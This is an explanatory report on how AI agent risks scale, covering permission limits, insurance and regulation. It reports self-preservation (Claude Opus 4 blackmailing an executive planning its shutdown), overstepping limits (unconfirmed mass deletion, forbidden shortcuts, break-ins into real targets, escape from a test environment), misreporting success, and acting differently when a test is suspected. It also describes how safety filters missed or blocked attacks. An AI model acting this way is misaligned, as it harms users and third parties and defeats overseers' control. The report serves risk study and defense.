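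Some models do respond to irreversibility. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents working from incomplete records went ahead more often when they could undo the action. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Opus 5 and some other models took fewer risks when a bet had stated consequences for an AI. But *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions moved from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation, then reported success.

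A model can recognize a danger and still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites. At the default setting, one DeepSeek model wrote down the problem in more than 80 percent of its harmful runs. For example, it noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking.

People may not reserve high-stakes work for reliable models either. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent trusted it less and wanted more confirmation when an action was irreversible and visible to others. But the task the researchers had presented as highest-stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature mattered most.

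### Hard tasks and attacks

Difficult tasks can raise both rate and severity. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on computing tasks with an official route and a forbidden shortcut, such as taking another team's budget without approval. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (1.9 percent) when the official route worked and in 37 of 210 (17.6 percent) when it was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but this changed only the importance of finishing the task, not the harm a violation would do. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

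Anthropic's data on agent use showed that people also tend to supervise hard tasks less. If people grant wider permissions for them too, misbehavior will be most common where it can do the most damage. Testing this would require data on difficulty, permissions and harm from the same sessions.

Attackers create a more direct link, because they choose valuable targets and then try to increase the damage. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with their simulated customer-service sessions, which have 12 steps each. An attack occurs in 3 percent of sessions and changes all three parts of their formula together:

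| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful financial action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of ordinary damage that people can undo | 85% | 25% |
| Reach, relative to an ordinary session | 1 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average in the simulation is $1,775, more than twice as much. Attacks cause 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions, and about a third of all attacks fall in that group.

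The simulation shows how a common cause can double expected harm, but its parameters are illustrative, so it is not evidence that attacks on real agents do so. It also shows why a misbehavior rate measured without attackers can be a poor predictor of the worst losses.

### Does a model behave differently when the target is real?

A model with a wrong goal might behave well in tests and on minor tasks until it has a real opportunity to do something serious. Its misbehavior would then be concentrated where the stakes are highest, and people could not predict it from a long clean record on minor tasks.

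Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment gave some support to this worry. Models managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. One version instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. But the researchers did not control which of these the model said, so something else may have influenced both its statement and its behavior.

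*SayDo* (2026) found a smaller gap when models controlled simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Such gaps could make a model look safer in tests than it is in real use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs that a model suspects a test are roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment tests than in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were in real use still put the chance of a test at 15 to 55 percent.

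The 2026 break-ins suggest a bias in the other direction, because some of the models did harm while insisting that their targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of the model in AISI's incident, explains how both biases can occur. A simulated test can overstate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are fake, since it may act more harmfully when nobody seems to be at risk. But a model may behave better if it thinks researchers are checking its alignment, and then the test can understate the danger.

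Anthropic examined the first possibility by editing the records of its own incidents and rerunning the models from the point just before they acted. Some edits made it clearer that the target was real, and others made it clearer that the model had no permission to attack it.

| Model | Evidence added | Reruns in which the model still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | about 45% |
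| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a long-established business | about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but they did not change what the model did. Even after the direct statement, it looked for a simulated place to upload its malicious package in 22 percent of reruns. Opus 4.7 already believed it was attacking a real company, so more proof of that made little difference. But it had assumed the company was part of the exercise, and evidence against that assumption did change its behavior.

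Neither model attacked more often when the target looked more real, which is evidence against the idea that either was waiting for a real target. The results also weaken the hope that visible stakes will make models careful, because Mythos 5 held back only when the evidence that the target was real was conclusive.

This may be partly because the model tends to continue what it has started. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise just before its next action, it stopped 90 percent of the time. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. The reruns all began partway through an attack, so they may understate how often the model would stop in a run from a fresh start.

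### When many agents fail at once

A common shock is one cause that makes many agents fail at the same time. Unlike a link between rate and severity, it doesn't change the expected total harm. If 1,000 agents each have an expected loss of $59, their expected total loss is $59,000 whether they fail separately or together. Failing together concentrates the losses, so there are more quiet years and a few much worse ones.

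Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80 percent of AI deployments. A bad update or an undiscovered weakness in one model could therefore affect thousands of otherwise unconnected businesses. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared model is also a more attractive target, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against every agent that has it. Dependence on a few models may thus raise both the rate of attacks and the number of agents each attack affects.

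The mathematics of averages shows why adding agents doesn't remove this risk. Let σ be the standard deviation of one agent's loss, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' losses. For n agents, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 256 independent agents, ρ is 0 and the result is σ/16, about 6 percent of the figure for one agent. If ρ is only 0.1, the result is 32 percent of the one-agent figure, and adding more agents barely lowers it.

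Nagaraj and Lee simulated the effect on capital, the money an owner would need to hold against unusually large losses. They used a 99 percent confidence level and counted only losses that people could recover from.

| | Capital needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 |

When the agents share a model, the capital needed rises about fivefold. This figure is also illustrative and depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption about how strongly a common factor links the agents.

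Real agents on the same model may be less alike than that. OpenAI's hacking tests showed that the instructions and software around a model can greatly change what it does, so two companies can get very different behavior from the same model. A shared model also lets its developer fix a flaw for every customer at once, so the danger is greatest when a flaw takes effect before the developer can correct it.

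That happened with conventional software on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed repair by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and no AI. It hit less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included many organizations that run essential services. The fault was therefore most common where a crash did the most harm, so rate and severity had a positive covariance. The simultaneous failures also slowed recovery, because technicians had to repair thousands of machines at once. A common shock can thus raise expected harm by making each failure more severe.

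### Why pooling fails insurers

Insurance works by pooling many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, annual claims exceed $18 million less than once in 100 years, so the insurer can charge a little over $10,000 per company and hold a modest reserve.

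Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only risk is a flaw that affects them all at once. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Insuring another 1,000 users of the same model would double both the premiums and the possible loss.

The insurer could not rely on past claims to detect this risk. With independent losses, it could expect about 200 claims in 20 years, enough to set a fair price. With the shared flaw, there is an 82 percent chance of no claims in that time. An insurer that set its prices from that record would charge far too little and might not survive the first disaster.

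Real portfolios fall between these extremes, and insurers can move toward the safer one by covering companies that use different models, or by combining AI risks with unrelated ones. To do so, they need to know which models their customers depend on, so Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track this across all their policies. They also advise insurers to exclude shocks that they can't yet insure, such as a failure at the company that supplies the model.

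Such an exclusion protects the insurer but leaves its customers uninsured against the shock that could hurt the most of them at once. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs) and government support. They warn that a disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage, as they did for terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

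## Can limits on permissions keep severity down?

Limits on permissions can keep severity down even as models become more capable. An agent that can spend only $10,000 a day can lose no more than that in a day, however skilled it is. But the most capable models may get past the limits, and companies may loosen them when wider permissions become more profitable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They divide the path to disaster into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on training those systems to behave well, which lowers the rate of misbehavior. Narayanan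 and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can decline to hand over the power, which makes misbehavior less severe.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals saw the need for caution when a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic, which had looked accurate in internal tests, missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand road testing any faster. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, enforce some of this caution.

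Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system has to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major decisions. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory.

A clean record on minor work is limited evidence that a model can be trusted with dangerous permissions, because the model may misbehave mainly in rare situations that minor work never produces. Justifying a dangerous permission also takes a very long record. Suppose a mistake could cost $10 million and a company will accept an expected loss of $10 per session. Mistakes must then occur in fewer than 1 in a million sessions, and by the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million clean sessions to show that. If a limit on permissions caps the loss at $10,000, the company needs only about 3,000 clean sessions before using the model.

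According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also coauthored the study by Rabanser and colleagues on measuring an agent's reliability, which the study treats as separate from its accuracy.

### How each limit works

Most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a preset threshold, like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Each kind of limit acts on a different part of expected harm:

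| Limit | What it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reach | Harm to whatever the agent still needs to use |
| Spending cap | Reach | Losses below the cap |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Share of damage that is permanent | Disruption before recovery, and harm that nobody can undo, such as leaks |
| Human approval | Rate of harmful actions that go through | Actions that a person approves by mistake |
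| Staged release | Reach of a faulty update | Faults that appear only after full release |
| Limit on actions per hour | Exposure | A single destructive action |

A delay works by giving people time to notice a mistake. Suppose staff have a 5 percent chance each hour of spotting a wrongful deletion. They would save the data 5 percent of the time if the provider erased it after one hour, and about 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^48) if it waited 48 hours. These odds stay the same even if the agent issues the command in nine seconds, as at PocketOS.

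Several moderate limits can together greatly reduce harm. If approval stops 60 percent of faulty updates, staged release confines the rest to 5 percent of users, and staff can undo 80 percent of the remaining damage, expected harm falls to 0.4 percent of its original level (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2). But this calculation holds only if the limits fail independently, which they did not at PocketOS, where one access token let the agent delete the backups along with the data.

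### A payment agent with and without a daily cap

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers from a very large account. The loss from each mistake follows the Pareto distribution used earlier, with a minimum of $100 and α of 1.1, and nobody recovers any of the money. The company then caps the agent's total spending at $10,000 a day. For simplicity, assume the agent makes at most one mistake a day and has spent none of that day's cap when it does.

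With a minimum loss m and a cap L, the average loss per mistake is

m + m/(α − 1) × [1 − (m/L)^(α − 1)]

| | No cap | $10,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per mistake | $1,100 | $470 |
| Average loss in the worst 1 percent of mistakes | $72,000 | $9,300 |
| Share of mistakes that cost more than $10,000 | 1 in 158 | None |
| Share that cost more than $1 million | 1 in 25,000 | None |

The cap changes the outcome of only 1 mistake in 158, but it removes 57 percent of expected harm, and it would remove a larger share if the distribution of losses had a heavier tail. To get the same reduction by improving the model, the developer would have to prevent 57 percent of all mistakes, and million-dollar losses would still be possible.

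A cap also limits how far severity can grow. If every uncapped loss became ten times larger, the average loss without the cap would rise from $1,100 to $11,000. With the cap, it would rise from $470 to about $3,060 and could never exceed $10,000.

A daily cap does not limit the total loss if the same fault continues for weeks. Suppose the agent wastes the full $10,000 every day, and an accountant who checks each evening has a 50 percent chance of noticing. The loss exceeds $100,000 only if the accountant misses the fault ten times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The chance of losing more than $200,000 is about 1 in a million. Because the cap stops the loss from growing by more than $10,000 a day, very large losses are unlikely even though each check misses the fault half the time.

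Limits on permissions keep severity down only if they cap the total across an agent's actions. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, Madhuri Chandoor uses customer refunds to show that a series of payments, each within the limit, can add up to more than the limit was meant to allow. Chandoor, who founded PromptHalo, recommends monitoring agents' behavior the way banks watch for fraud.

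The cap requires a person to step in on any day when the company legitimately owes more than $10,000. If that happens often, managers will want to raise the cap. A $1 million cap would still lower the average loss per mistake to about $700, but a single mistake could then ruin a small company.

### Why repair cannot replace prevention

A company can make up for a recoverable loss by detecting and repairing it, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of detection or repair can make up for irreversible harm.

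Their example requires the average financial loss in the worst 1 percent of an agent's sessions to stay below $2,500. Under the worst attack scenario they consider, about 0.594 percent of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Suppose review and repair eliminate every other loss. The worst 1 percent of sessions still contains all of these transfers, so its average loss is at least

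$50,000 × 0.594% ÷ 1% ≈ $29,700

Many of the transfers exceed the minimum, and the simulated figure is about $148,000. Spending more on backups or detection does not reduce that figure. The company has to make the transfers impossible, for example by removing the permission or sending such payments through a separate process that the agent does not control.

In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, the cheapest design that kept the average loss in the worst cases within the limit had to prevent about 99 percent of these irreversible transfers, even though prevention was the most expensive control per unit. A rule that only kept the transfers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions would have required preventing about 90 percent of them.

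The proof depends mainly on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible transfer before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee say each company has to check whether this holds for its own systems. If a reviewer can block some transfers in time, review can partly replace prevention. Based on their simulated figures, review would have to block about 98 percent of the transfers, regardless of size, to meet the $2,500 limit.

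In a separate simulation, reviewers can block harmful actions. They have limited time, look at the most conspicuous actions first, and stop 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine. With review alone, about 660 sessions per million still end in an irreversible transfer. At the simulated median of $80,000 each, those transfers would cost about $53 million.

The figure of 660 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Nagaraj and Lee chose the values for the reviewers' success rate, the share of sessions under attack (3 percent) and the frequency of irreversible transfers. Better reviewers or fewer attacks would lower the figure.

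Whether an action can be reversed sometimes depends on how the system is designed. If a bank holds every large transfer for a day before sending it, the company can cancel a mistaken one during that time, though the hold makes these payments slower.

### Approvals and filters in practice

Human approval can prevent irreversible harm, but only if people read the requests. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of systems in which a person must approve every action. They expect that the person will start approving requests without checking them, or that the system will lose out to a faster but less safe product. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Many developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also approved actions without looking closely.

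Claude Code's Plan Mode replaces these requests with the agent's whole plan, which the user can edit or approve before work begins. This gives people one thing to read carefully instead of dozens. But a plan cannot cover events that nobody expects. At PocketOS, a plan written before the login problem would probably have looked harmless.

A model can also check in with the user for help when it reaches such a point. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Checking in helps with problems the model detects, but not with wrong guesses it makes confidently.

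Automatic filters can review permission requests without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic tested the filter in Claude Code's auto mode on records of the three main 2026 break-ins and found that it would have stopped two of them. When the filter denies an action, it blocks it before it runs and gives the agent the reason. Claude Code asks the user only after repeated denials.

The share of actions it would have denied differed greatly between the models. If each denial were independent of the last, these rates would imply very different waits before a person became involved:

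| Model | Actions the filter would have denied | Average number of actions before three denials in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 |
| Internal research model | 7% | About 3,100 |

With the research model, the separate limit of 20 denials per session would bring in a person sooner, but still only after nearly 300 actions.

The outcome also depended on how each model reacted when the filter blocked an action. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the filter also blocked. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but the filter seldom blocked it. Anthropic suspects this was because the run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow.

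That failure shows how a filter differs from a fixed limit. A filter has to assess whether each action is acceptable, so it can be wrong about the situation in the same way as the agent. A fixed limit, such as a spending cap, stays the same even if the agent or the filter is wrong.

Stricter filters can also block legitimate work. The filters that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each of the three records, and one flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic leaves these filters off during hacking tests because they would block so much of the intended work. It has also built new monitors that reliably catch these break-ins, but it built them after the incidents, so catching the same cases is only weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

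All of these results come from replaying three incidents at one company. They show that a filter can stop serious harm, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

### Why companies may grant more anyway

Useful work often requires broad permissions. An agent that handles refunds needs access to customer records and payments, and one that repairs a live system must be able to change it. Small permissions also add up. Fifty agents that can each spend $10,000 a day can together lose $500,000 a day if the same fault affects them all.

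Competition adds to the pressure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they focus on the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

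The AI Futures Project adds that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals had been slow to adopt prediction tools. This is good evidence that the use of AI for advice spreads quickly, but doctors who ask a chatbot for advice are not giving it permission to prescribe.

The evidence on agents is mixed. Stein's data on high-stakes occupations other than finance mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but approvals in software development have loosened rapidly, which fits the AI Futures Project's view. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, but the AI Futures Project considers the military, governments and AI companies the most important adopters.

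Permission limits may also fail because a capable model can gain access that people didn't mean to give it, as OpenAI's models did when they got out of their test environment in July 2026. An agent that gained control of the system enforcing a spending cap, for example, could remove the cap.

The two camps agree on much of this for current systems. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project wrote that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and deny it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centers and nuclear weapons.

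The AI Futures Project members expect controls to fail as models become increasingly superhuman, so they consider it essential to solve alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. The 2026 break-ins are evidence against relying on a single barrier, but they do not settle whether controls will keep working as models improve. Hugging Face contained the intrusion after OpenAI's barrier had failed, which is how layered defenses are meant to work.

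Limits on a company's own agents also don't restrain an attacker's agents. The writer Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labor market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption, so slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse.

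They recommend building resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their systems before attackers do. This would lower severity no matter who ran the agent. They think restricting access to advanced models can gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up. They also concede that governments have been slow to invest in resilience and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

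### Liability, insurance and withdrawn access

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can erode safety, as it did in mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They argue that this happens when companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, and stops when regulation makes them bear it. Their main example is self-driving cars. Cruise lost its license after taking a more aggressive approach than its rival Waymo, which leads the field in safety. Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax safety culture.

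Social media is their counterexample, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Agents could resemble either industry. A company can usually tell when its own agent has deleted its database, but a victim of someone else's agent may not know whom to sue.

Liability also works poorly for the largest losses, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the losses in the uncapped payment distribution fell on other people who could sue, a company with $5 million in assets would be unable to pay the part of any loss above $5 million. With α at 1.1, that part makes up about 31 percent of expected harm. The company would therefore have too little reason to prevent the largest losses. Compulsory insurance or a hard limit on permissions could correct this.

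Insurers currently do little to reward caution. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that were not written or priced for agents. A company may therefore pay the same premium whether its agent can read one folder or empty a bank account. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their customers manage AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reports having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

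Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. The company that chose the system's permissions then bears those losses itself, which gives it a reason to narrow the permissions but can also leave it unable to compensate victims. Trout and colleagues therefore prefer explicit coverage priced according to the system's safeguards and safety test results. Under such a policy, the daily cap in the payment example could lower the premium, and the company could compare that saving with the cost of handling large payments by hand.

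Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported by The Next Web, only 11 percent felt fully prepared to deploy agents. Yet business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. Companies may be expanding their use of AI quickly, even if more slowly than they would like. None of these figures measures permissions directly.

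Companies also tighten limits after something goes wrong. Railway extended its delay on deletions after the PocketOS incident, and OpenAI quarantined the research model that had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

These corrections are the best practical evidence that severity doesn't have to keep rising. They work well when early losses are moderate and resemble later ones. But if losses are heavy-tailed, a company may see only small losses for years, loosen its limits as a result, and then suffer a loss it cannot survive.

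### Laws that look at severity

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

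Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, so the law applies before any disaster happens. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

This threshold singles out rare, very severe incidents, which a count of incidents does not distinguish from the rest. But it is so high that Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would be less than half of the required amount. The definition also doesn't combine losses from separate incidents, so none of a thousand incidents costing $5 million each would qualify, even though together they would total $5 billion.

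The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. It counts an incident as serious if it leads to one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the last category requires the disruption to be irreversible, a power outage caused by an agent might not qualify under it if engineers fully restored the grid, even if the outage had been very costly.

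Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

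Neither law caps what an agent may spend, delete or control. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest, because they require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them.
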